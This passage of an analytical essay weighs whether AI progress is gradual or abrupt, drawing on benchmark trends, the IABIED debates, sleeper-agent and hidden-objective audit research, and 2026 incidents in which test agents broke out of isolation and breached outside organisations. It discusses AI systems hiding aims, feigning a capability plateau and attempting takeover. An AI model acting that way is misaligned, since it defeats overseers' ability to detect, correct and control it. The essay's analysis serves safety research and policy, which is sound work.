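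AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too large to detect abrupt progress in this index. At 8 points a year, a ten-year jump would have to add 80 points at once, but the index rose only about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A usable threshold for this series would have to be measured in months.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training, produced a much steeper curve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score among leading models was 0.50 per cent when it released the test in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September on the foundation's standard set-up. With the July score included, the results show a steep rise rather than a single jump from near zero, though each of the two increases was still about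 30 points.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, using a different set-up with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the standard set-up. Anyone who assumes continuity in AI systems therefore has to specify whether "system" means the trained model alone or the model and the software around it. If it means both, developers can make a system much more capable without training anything.

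The near-zero starting score is also partly a result of how people design benchmarks. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, because a test they already pass is of little use for measuring progress. A new test will often show a low score followed by a rise, even if general ability grows at a constant rate. People who expect smooth progress therefore have a fair reason not to treat ARC-AGI-3 as a typical sample of abilities, although benchmark design doesn't explain why the rise took six months rather than three years.

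The third series comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold growth a year), compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019 (3.6-fold a year). Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months per doubling, or eightfold growth a year, so it is uncertain how much growth has sped up.

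METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The estimate could be the same whether the true horizon was 17 hours, which would be close to the earlier trend, or several months, which would be a large leap. The series therefore shows fast growth up to that point but provides almost no evidence about whether a jump followed.

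### Why an average is smoother than its parts

The index is much smoother than ARC-AGI-3 partly because it combines many tests. If 40 benchmarks each went from 0 to 100 in a single day, and those days were spread evenly over four years, the average would rise by 2.5 points about every five weeks. On a graph of the whole period, those jumps would look almost like a straight line.

If all 40 benchmarks jumped on the same day, the average would jump by 100 points. A smooth average is therefore evidence that the abilities it covers did not all appear together. This counts somewhat against Bensinger's view that a general method brings many abilities at once, at least for the models and tests so far. He can reply that current models don't have the method yet.

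An average can also hide a jump in the ability that matters. In the example, the score on a test of breaking into computers could go from 0 to 100 overnight and raise the average by only 2.5 points. Yudkowsky made a similar point about world output in 2021. He expected it to stay on trend until an AI could bypass the human economy altogether, because output sums so many activities and bottlenecks in some limit the gains from others.

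### The same record, different futures

The table compares the two views. The entries on the index and ARC-AGI-3 are reconstructions from what the two men said in 2021.

| Observation or question | Christiano's view | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise in a broad index | Expected | Allowed, because totals stay smooth |
| Steep rise on one new test | Likelier if few people had worked on it | Unsurprising |
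| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% |
| World output before the most powerful AI | Doubles within four years first | May stay near its usual trend |
| Warning from slower self-improving AI | Years | Possibly hours, possibly years |

The first three rows cover things that have already happened, and none of them is strong evidence for one view over the other. The steady index slightly favours Christiano, because he predicted smooth progress more firmly than Yudkowsky predicted anything. Olympiad gold favours Yudkowsky, mainly on the speed of progress. Neither result is much evidence about the last two rows, where the views are far apart.

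The last row came up when the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra joined the debate and asked how long an AI would take to improve itself, without human help, from around human level to far beyond it. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to do this in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about how long before. Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs might halve each year at the current rate of progress. Going from two years, or about 17,500 hours, to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on this simple curve the slower AI would come about 13 years before the faster one. He expected progress to speed up once AI did much of the research, which would shorten the interval, but he still expected years of warning. Yudkowsky thought the interval might be less than two years, because self-improvement might have a threshold like a nuclear pile's.

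Alexander reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Someone who shares that estimate and accepts the diluted ratio of 1.14 from the Olympiad example would raise it to about 36 per cent.

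## The gap between AI that cannot take over and AI that can

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the last stage of AI development, which no existing system has reached. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can run the most important test of that stage in advance. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their thesis is that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

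### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI systems by whether they could defeat humanity. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, quotes the passage in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before", an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. "After", it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers can no longer correct a failure once an AI is this capable, so their methods must work the first time, under conditions they could not test.

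The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains why an AI's good behaviour before it can take over proves so little. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. The residents can still overpower Bob and deny him the real job, so he has good reason to behave whatever his intentions. An AI that can't take over is in a similar position.

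Developers might try to trick a weak AI into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this tests only an AI that is easy to fool, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Developers might also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with real power. But its workings may change as it becomes more capable or builds successors, so the prediction depends on an untested theory of how minds change. The supplement grants that engineers with strong theories sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have no comparable theories.

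Their example of a theory that fails outside its tested range is Newtonian mechanics. It made accurate predictions in a huge number of cases, but it would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. One of the few early hints was a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. However, Newton's error grows smoothly with speed. The factor by which his formula for momentum is wrong is

1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

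where v is the spacecraft's speed and c is the speed of light. This is about 1.005 at a tenth of the speed of light and 2.3 at nine tenths. Engineers who launched a series of ever faster probes would have seen the error grow long before it ruined a mission. The example therefore shows how dangerous it is to skip the intermediate speeds, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason why intermediate AI systems would not reveal the problem in the same way.

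Adler considers getting a second chance by detecting a misaligned superintelligence early and switching it off. He points out that the detection method would then have to work the first time. He is torn about this, because he feels it should be possible to add some robustness.

### What continuity does to the gap

Yudkowsky restated the argument in a comment on Boaz Barak's *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025), writing that continuous motion from "before" to "after" "does not change the need to generalize across them". He complained that some readers always mistake this for a claim about a sudden takeoff or a single dominant AI.

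His point is compatible with Kulveit's argument for in-between systems. Even if developers build a system at every level of ability, they must at some stage go from systems that could not take over to systems that could. But continuity can make neighbouring systems more alike, so a method that works on one is more likely to work on the next. A commenter compared this to the way a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Yudkowsky expects more trouble when AI becomes able to take over, because it then has a new option.

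An AI whose ability rises smoothly can still change its behaviour abruptly when it gains a new option. Another commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point per day, and which will act once the estimate reaches 23 per cent. It behaves well for 22 days and attempts a takeover on the 23rd. If the developers can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it acts on day 18, when its true chance is 18 per cent. They would probably stop it and learn something, but they would have accepted nearly a one-in-five risk of losing control.

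"One shot" is also slightly misleading. One commenter argued that people can lose only once but have to keep succeeding, because each new superintelligence may need better methods than the last. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that 20 in a row are safe is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance that all are safe never falls below about 98 per cent. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether safety methods improve faster than the systems become more dangerous.

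### Barak's sequence of models

Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks the book's division into before and after is too binary. He expects a long sequence of models from many companies, with no clear point at which superintelligence arrives. His version of the Bob story has many Bobs, each with real power and real chances to misuse it. The early ones work as interns, later ones manage teams, and still later ones might include the real mayor of a town or the head of a province.

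Barak argues that a takeover could come without warning only if several unlikely things all happened. Some model Mₙ must start pursuing its own goals covertly. It must care only about taking over the world, and identify with its successors closely enough to wait until one of them, Mₙ₊ₖ, can do it. All the Bobs must also hide their intentions perfectly, although current AI systems aren't perfect at anything. Barak expects the tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one model to the next, so that people can measure it long before superintelligence. If the tendency grows, he expects accidents and harm to grow with it.

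He also questions whether takeover is a single event. A hostile group could control a company, a small state or the United States, and he asks which of these would count as a takeover. An AI that already ran a company could pursue its goals immediately, so he finds it odd to assume that it would keep pretending for the sake of a successor. If many copies of an AI each decide whether to escape, some may try too early and get caught. If each of 300 copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing itself, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But copies of one model are likely to reason alike, so their mistakes would not be independent.

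The book's fictional AI, Sable, turns against its makers during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe a safety technique would work one day and fail completely after such a run. A commenter replied that methods often look good under light training and fail under heavier training, as when a model learns to exploit flaws in how developers score it. Barak agreed that things can get worse with scale. He distinguished a completely new training run from a short period of additional training on an existing model, and expected developers to notice the deterioration in either case.

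Barak takes self-improvement more seriously as a possible source of a break in continuity. Suppose one model takes 8 months to train, its successor takes 4 and the next takes 2. He notes that even this would not happen in split seconds, and the training times add up to 16 months (8 + 4 + 2 + …). However, the fifth model takes only two weeks to train and the seventh less than four days, which leaves little time to study either.

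Barak thinks humanity will have many chances to get AI safety right before the consequences of failure are world-ending, but that it may still waste them all.

### What evidence would count

Barak calls the book's viewpoint "anti empirical". He suspects that no progress in making current AI safe would change its authors' minds, because all such evidence comes from before the gap. Clara Collier's review *More Was Possible* (2025) similarly calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In her view, the book uses facts about current AI when they support its case and falls back on pure reasoning when they don't. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

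When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations, one commenter answered for himself. He said that either of two results would substantially change his expectations, though probably not his overall view. One was for current models to almost never fail at safety tasks they are capable of doing well, which would mean they almost never lied in their written reasoning, deleted a user's code or wrongly refused a request. The other was for researchers to fully understand how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works.

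Another commenter warned against the first standard, because developers who try to push a failure rate to zero will see every reduction as progress. A researcher who had co-written a paper on AI deception that Barak cited raised a more specific problem. He expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default as models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, even if nobody had fixed the underlying cause.

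This is a good reason to give clean tests little weight, but it also limits what failed tests can show. If a clean record wouldn't make someone any less worried, a bad record can't make them more worried. Someone who cites today's failures as evidence for the book's thesis must therefore accept that fewer failures would have been some evidence against it. The near-zero standard meets this requirement. The supplement also allows for another kind of evidence. It says that a sufficiently good theory of cognition could connect laboratory results to what an AI would do with real power.

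Barak says he would take the other side more seriously if AI systems crossed a threshold and began to behave completely strategically, or if someone found a way to raise intelligence without more computing power. A commenter asked people who expect gradual progress to predict the least worrying event that would lead to a pause in development. The request is fair because warnings help only if people act on them.

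### Collier's and MacAskill's criticisms

Collier argues that the book needs a radical discontinuity, even though its authors deny it. If progress is continuous, she writes, people will have "more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a MIRI researcher, compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Earlier work on spacecraft helps with that attempt but doesn't provide a second. On this view, current safety research is relevant but insufficient, and failures on weaker AI give practice at a different, probably easier task.

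The asteroid comparison separates two easily confused questions, whether people can recover from a failure and how much they can learn from earlier work about the final attempt. Continuity mainly affects the second. An engineer who has deflected a hundred harmless asteroids still has only one attempt at the lethal one, but has a much better chance of succeeding than one who has deflected none.

Collier answered that the book claims doom is nearly certain, not just that the risk is unacceptable, and that she would agree with the weaker claim. She also said a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be able to take over the world, because that depends on the AI and on the world it faces. The biologists she had spoken to doubted that an AI could design the weapons in takeover stories without many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI exceeds human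 experts but still can't defeat people who have their own AI.

They also disagreed about whether Sable is discontinuous with earlier AI. Collier saw Sable as an AI that acquires new abilities and desires overnight. A commenter replied that its new behaviour comes from more thinking and a few technical advances, and resembles the way current models cheat on programming tests. Collier then asked why lessons from those models would not help to contain Sable. The more closely Sable resembles earlier models, the more the book needs to explain why those lessons fail. The main explanation left is that Sable's options have changed.

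The philosopher William MacAskill argued that gradual progress would let AI help with the safety work. Humans would first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align the next one, and so on. He has estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent, which he considers far too high, but he objected to the book's confidence. He asked how anyone can be so sure that current work, if it is merely "insufficient", will remain so with more time and a great deal of AI assistance.

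Rob Bensinger replied that progress probably won't stay slow and steady all the way to superintelligence. Even if it did, he thought the extra time would help researchers no more than having ten years instead of one would have helped alchemists. This comparison assumes that researchers will still lack the basic theory, whereas MacAskill expects AI to help them find it. MacAskill's plan also has a weakness, because it requires each AI helper to be honest about the next system. If one helper hides its aims, it can pass them on to the next system, and every later step may still look successful.

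### Abilities X and Y

A commenter named Ryan described when such concealment would matter most. In this scenario, AI systems above some ability level X can reliably hide their aims, takeover becomes possible at a much higher level Y, and the systems are willing to let a later one act for them. Researchers can then study deceptive systems only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

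Systems just below X may be the most useful to study, but they are already hard to catch hiding bad aims. If a safety method appears to work on them, researchers can't easily tell whether it removed those aims or made the system slightly better at hiding them. Ryan called this scenario relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He broadly agreed with Barak that people can study deceptive AI beforehand, perhaps by creating systems with conflicting goals that would take risks or accept deals. Barak agreed that deception and collusion are among the hardest problems to study, and added that researchers might find that they get worse with scale.

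Three hypotheses make different predictions about such a sequence of systems.

| Hypothesis | Below X | Between X and Y | Above Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training removes bad aims | Failures, becoming rarer | Almost no failures | No takeover attempt |
| Training teaches systems to hide bad aims | Failures, becoming rarer | Almost no failures | A takeover attempt |
| Bad aims remain visible | Failures, becoming larger | Still larger failures | Possible takeover, after many warnings |

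(The third hypothesis denies that systems can reliably hide at X, so for it X is just a level on the scale.)

Between X and Y, the first two hypotheses predict the same record, so that record is not evidence for one over the other. Only observations above Y can distinguish them. Barak thinks the second hypothesis is very unlikely and expects the third to be true if training fails.

In an invented example, someone gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. A clean record between X and Y has a probability of 95 per cent under each of the first two and 5 per cent under the third. After seeing one, she should update to 70, 28 and 2 per cent. She is right to feel safer, because her confidence that training works has risen by 20 points. But her probability for hidden bad aims has also risen, and the odds between the first two hypotheses are still 2.5 to 1.

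The ratio is exactly 1 only if hiding is perfect, which Barak disputes. Suppose instead that each generation of systems with hidden aims has some chance of giving itself away, independently of the others, and that honest systems never raise a false alarm. The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty after a clean record is then

1 / (1 − s)ⁿ

where s is the chance of exposure per generation and n is the number of generations between X and Y.

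| Chance of exposure per generation | 1 generation | 5 generations | 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 3.1 | 9.3 |

Barak's long sequence of models is most useful in the bottom right of this table, where many generations each have a fair chance of making a mistake. If developers cross the whole range in one generation, or testers have the same blind spot in every generation, a clean record provides very little evidence. Continuity therefore helps Barak's case only if developers take small steps and have tests that a deceptive system can fail.

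### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although their developers had meant to keep them isolated. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work.

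These events fit Barak's prediction that serious failures would become visible well before AI could take over. They count against the view that AI would behave well until it could take over, and against claims that current methods already keep AI agents within their limits. But the MIRI researcher who answered Collier had written in 2025 that he didn't think anyone believed there would be no warning signs. Since the book's defenders also expected visible failures in weak systems, the incidents are only slight evidence for Barak's view over theirs.

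In the X and Y model, these systems were either below X or not trying to hide. METR's investigation found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The attack was serious misconduct, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would conceal a long-term plan. The list of known incidents also leaves out any system that hid successfully.

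Detection also took time. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the attack ended on 13 July, and the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Barak's argument depends on people noticing failures in time to correct them, and a week's delay matters more if systems are improving quickly.

In the discussion under Barak's post, a commenter who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, said he would be reassured if AIs were repeatedly caught after plotting against their own developer and taking over its data centre or winning its leaders' trust, before any AI could succeed. He thought this would give people several chances to learn how to control systems of that power, but he did not expect to see it happen even once. The disclosed incidents fall short of this, so they neither contradict his expectation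 nor provide the practice he had in mind.

If such incidents became rare in 2027, the record alone would not show whether developers had fixed the cause or the systems had become better at avoiding detection.

### Models with a planted flaw

To find out what a clean record means, researchers need cases where they already know whether a model is hiding something, which they can create by deliberately training a flaw into a model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes language models trained to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could make them better at recognising their trigger, so they looked safer but kept the flaw.

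Researchers at Anthropic later found that a simple measurement of these models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. They cautioned that a flaw that arose naturally might be harder to detect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could use the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not.

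Planting a flaw in a model tests a method against a known answer, as Mendeleev's check on selenium did. But systems above X lie beyond the known cases, and researchers lack independent grounds for treating planted flaws as the same kind of thing as natural ones, which would develop alongside the model's other abilities rather than being inserted on purpose.

Suppose an audit finds 75 per cent of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it works equally well on natural flaws, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.25, or 4, in favour of an honest model. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it works on natural flaws at all, a flawed model passes with a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1, or 62.5 per cent, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6.

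A failed audit is easier to interpret than a successful one, because a method that can't find a flaw researchers planted in a weak model is unlikely to find one that a stronger model is trying to conceal. Tests with planted flaws are therefore more useful for identifying bad safety methods than for showing that good ones will keep working on stronger models.

### Learning about black holes from fluids

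Physicists face a similar problem with black holes. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit faint radiation. A black hole as heavy as the sun would radiate at about 60 billionths of a kelvin, far colder than the 2.7-kelvin radiation that fills space, so astronomers have no practical way to detect it. William Unruh showed in 1981 that a fluid flowing faster than sound can trap sound waves much as a black hole traps light, and that the equations for the two cases have the same form. Experimenters have since reported the equivalent of Hawking's radiation in an extremely cold gas.

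Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that such an experiment can support Hawking's claim about real black holes. Matching equations are not enough, because they might be wrong for one of the two systems. Hawking's calculation involves wavelengths so short that known physics may no longer apply. Dardashti and colleagues therefore also rely on "universality arguments", independent reasons to think the radiation hardly depends on a system's small-scale structure. If that is true of both fluids and black holes, a result in one is evidence about the other.

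Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2021) reply in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that this assumes what it is meant to show. To apply the result to black holes, physicists must already accept that the model describes black holes adequately, and an experiment on a gas can't establish that.

Each side is partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that fluids, gases and black holes all share the mechanism, a 20 per cent chance that only the laboratory systems share it, and a 40 per cent chance that none do. Each system has a 50 per cent chance of producing the radiation, and systems that share the mechanism give the same result. Detecting the radiation in one laboratory system raises the probability that black holes produce it from 50 to 70 per cent. Detecting it in three different systems raises that probability to 79 per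 cent. Further laboratory detections cannot raise it above 83 per cent, because they cannot distinguish a mechanism shared by all the systems from one shared only by the laboratory systems. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues found a limit of this type in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2019).

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes much the same objection to laboratory studies of AI as Crowther and colleagues make to experiments on fluids. However many tests researchers run on systems below X, the results might not show whether a safety method works at every level of ability or only below X. Barak needs something like a universality argument, meaning independent reasons to think that bad aims leave the same detectable signs in weak and strong systems. Researchers could look for those reasons by studying how such aims form inside a model and whether the same process occurs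 across designs and levels of ability.

Unlike the gas a physicist studies, a system above X might recognise an experiment and change its behaviour to mislead the experimenter. Measurements that the system can't easily influence would therefore be more useful than further tests of its behaviour.

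## Choosing a gradual path: the 2026 calls to slow AI development

Barak's argument depends on developers moving in small steps, and in 2026 many of them asked for a way to do so. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable AI of the day. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause. It says that the world lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026) and that people "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026).

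In the terms of the dispute between Kulveit and Bensinger, the letter is a claim about what is desirable, not a prediction that AI will develop smoothly. People who were sure of smooth development would have less reason to ask for a way to slow it down.

The wish for a gradual path is older than the letter. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt. He wanted OpenAI to release increasingly capable systems early and often so that society could get used to each one, whereas the letter calls for a way to go slower.

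### Proposals, pauses and refusals

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter. He gives two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Second, he fears that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposes independent evaluators inside every company, then limits agreed among democratic countries, then an agreement that includes authoritarian ones. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to halt training.

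Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time for alignment risks was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn so much from current models, he writes, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument relies on the continuity assumption that today's models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. If there is a break between them, researchers would learn little about the dangerous models from the extra year.

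Some AI development then slowed. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that OpenAI then fixed, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

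Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

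At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future models. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people. The ceiling could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

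### The space and the path through it

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Pacing therefore concerns the path developers take through the space of intelligent systems. A law can limit the length of their steps, but it cannot change how much neighbouring systems differ in behaviour. The path can be gradual or abrupt whether the space is smooth or broken.

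| | Developers take small steps | Developers take large steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth space** | A company tests a new model after each doubling of training compute and finds slightly better deceivers each time | A company goes straight to a thousand times the compute, and nobody ever builds the mediocre deceivers in between |
| **Broken space** | A company tests after each doubling, and one doubling turns a hopeless deceiver into an expert | A company crosses the break in one large step, and nobody can tell whether smaller steps would have given any warning |

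In both cases with large steps, the public sees a weak system and then a strong one, and cannot tell from this record whether a system of intermediate strength was possible.

Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, came closest to openly choosing large steps. It announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Its researchers would still have to train weaker systems along the way, but the company would not release them. Development can therefore be gradual inside a laboratory but sudden for everyone else. Willison notes that Sutskever also signed the July letter.

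In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models well enough. His proposal shows how hard it is to take small steps when nobody knows whether the space is smooth. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as models improve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code.

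The table lists OpenAI's figures, as given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, alongside the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next piece. This probability is e^(−log-perplexity) if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct next piece | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
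| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki writes that nobody could predict that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear in the last range, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity would therefore control the length of each step but not which abilities might appear during it. It would still give testers a point at which to stop and check. Companies would also have trouble comparing their scores, because they train on different data and divide text into pieces differently.

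### From wanting a gradual path to expecting one

Although the letter expresses a wish, it gives a forecaster real information, because the people who signed it can affect what happens. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A wish can raise the probability of a gradual path if it leads people to try for one and if trying helps:

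chance of a gradual path = P(they try) × P(gradual if they try) + P(they don't) × P(gradual if they don't)

Suppose a gradual path has a 30 per cent chance if the main developers and governments try for one and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. If the letter raises the chance that they try from 20 to 60 per cent, the chance of a gradual path rises from 14 to 22 per cent. If trying made no difference, the chance of a gradual path would stay at 10 per cent however many people signed.

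Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, predicts that people will try to slow AI development because the speed of progress will eventually alarm them. It is more doubtful that trying will help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company may prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A thousand employees who want a slower path may therefore fail to get one, even if every rival's employees want the same.

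Much also depends on China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have proved, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. If this is right, a slowdown by one country alone is more likely to succeed than most people assume. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

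Wanting smoothness is not a reason to believe in it. The letter can change how people build AI, but it is not evidence about whether neighbouring systems behave alike. A forecaster who expects a gradual path because companies will agree on limits should lose that confidence if the talks collapse. Someone who stays just as confident either has separate evidence about the systems or is mistaking a hope for evidence.

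In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects something like this in Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risk very small. He complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Amodei has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The first complaint is more serious. A belief that suits its holder may still be true, as with the biased searches Kelly describes, but then there should be reasons for it that others can check.

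Beliefs can also change outcomes. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold it stop trying to prevent doom. Belief in a gradual path could be self-defeating. A government that is sure it will see a weak version of every dangerous system first has less reason to demand a waiting period, and without that period, developers may skip the weak versions.

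### Time to stop and time to fix

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit argues that continuity gives overseers a chance to notice that some critical quantity is rising more steeply and then slow down or halt. The commenter who imagined an AI going from preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours doubted that this chance is worth much. The commenter actually expected the rise to take a year or two, but thought that time would be wasted because the safety problems have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. A rise over thirty years, in the commenter's view, would be "a different game".

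In reply to the 24-hour case, Kulveit argued that a world able to build such a system would probably already contain others that learn very fast, so this one would not catch people unprepared. He also thought that, after a small AI disaster, developers might already be monitoring training closely enough to stop it partway. In the two-year case, he thought AI might frighten people before it became fully general, by becoming good at manipulating them or in some other way. Companies would also be under less pressure to build AGI if more limited AI services were already providing large economic benefits.

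The 24-hour and two-year cases test different things. To stop in time, overseers need

time from alarm to danger > time to notice + time to stop

If the alarm sounds a quarter of the way through the 24 hours and the danger begins at three quarters, developers have 12 hours to act. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, so acting within 12 hours would require much faster monitoring. In the two-year case, the same fractions leave developers a year, which is plenty of time to stop but perhaps not enough to solve the problem. They could take longer to solve it if they stayed stopped, but the commenter thought competition would prevent that. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly calls for each stage of development to last long enough for people to make the next one safe, even if AI does most of the safety research.

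The events of 2026 are loosely relevant to these guesses. Something close to Kulveit's small disaster happened in July, and it helped to persuade Amodei. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can halt despite competition, although OpenAI says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". But it lasted 11 days, and the commenter had expected even two years to be too short.

Another commenter objected that the alarm might fail because a misaligned AI could pretend to level off at about human ability while it kept improving. Its score would then stop rising when overseers most needed to see it rise, and the inequality would be useless because they would measure the first term wrongly.

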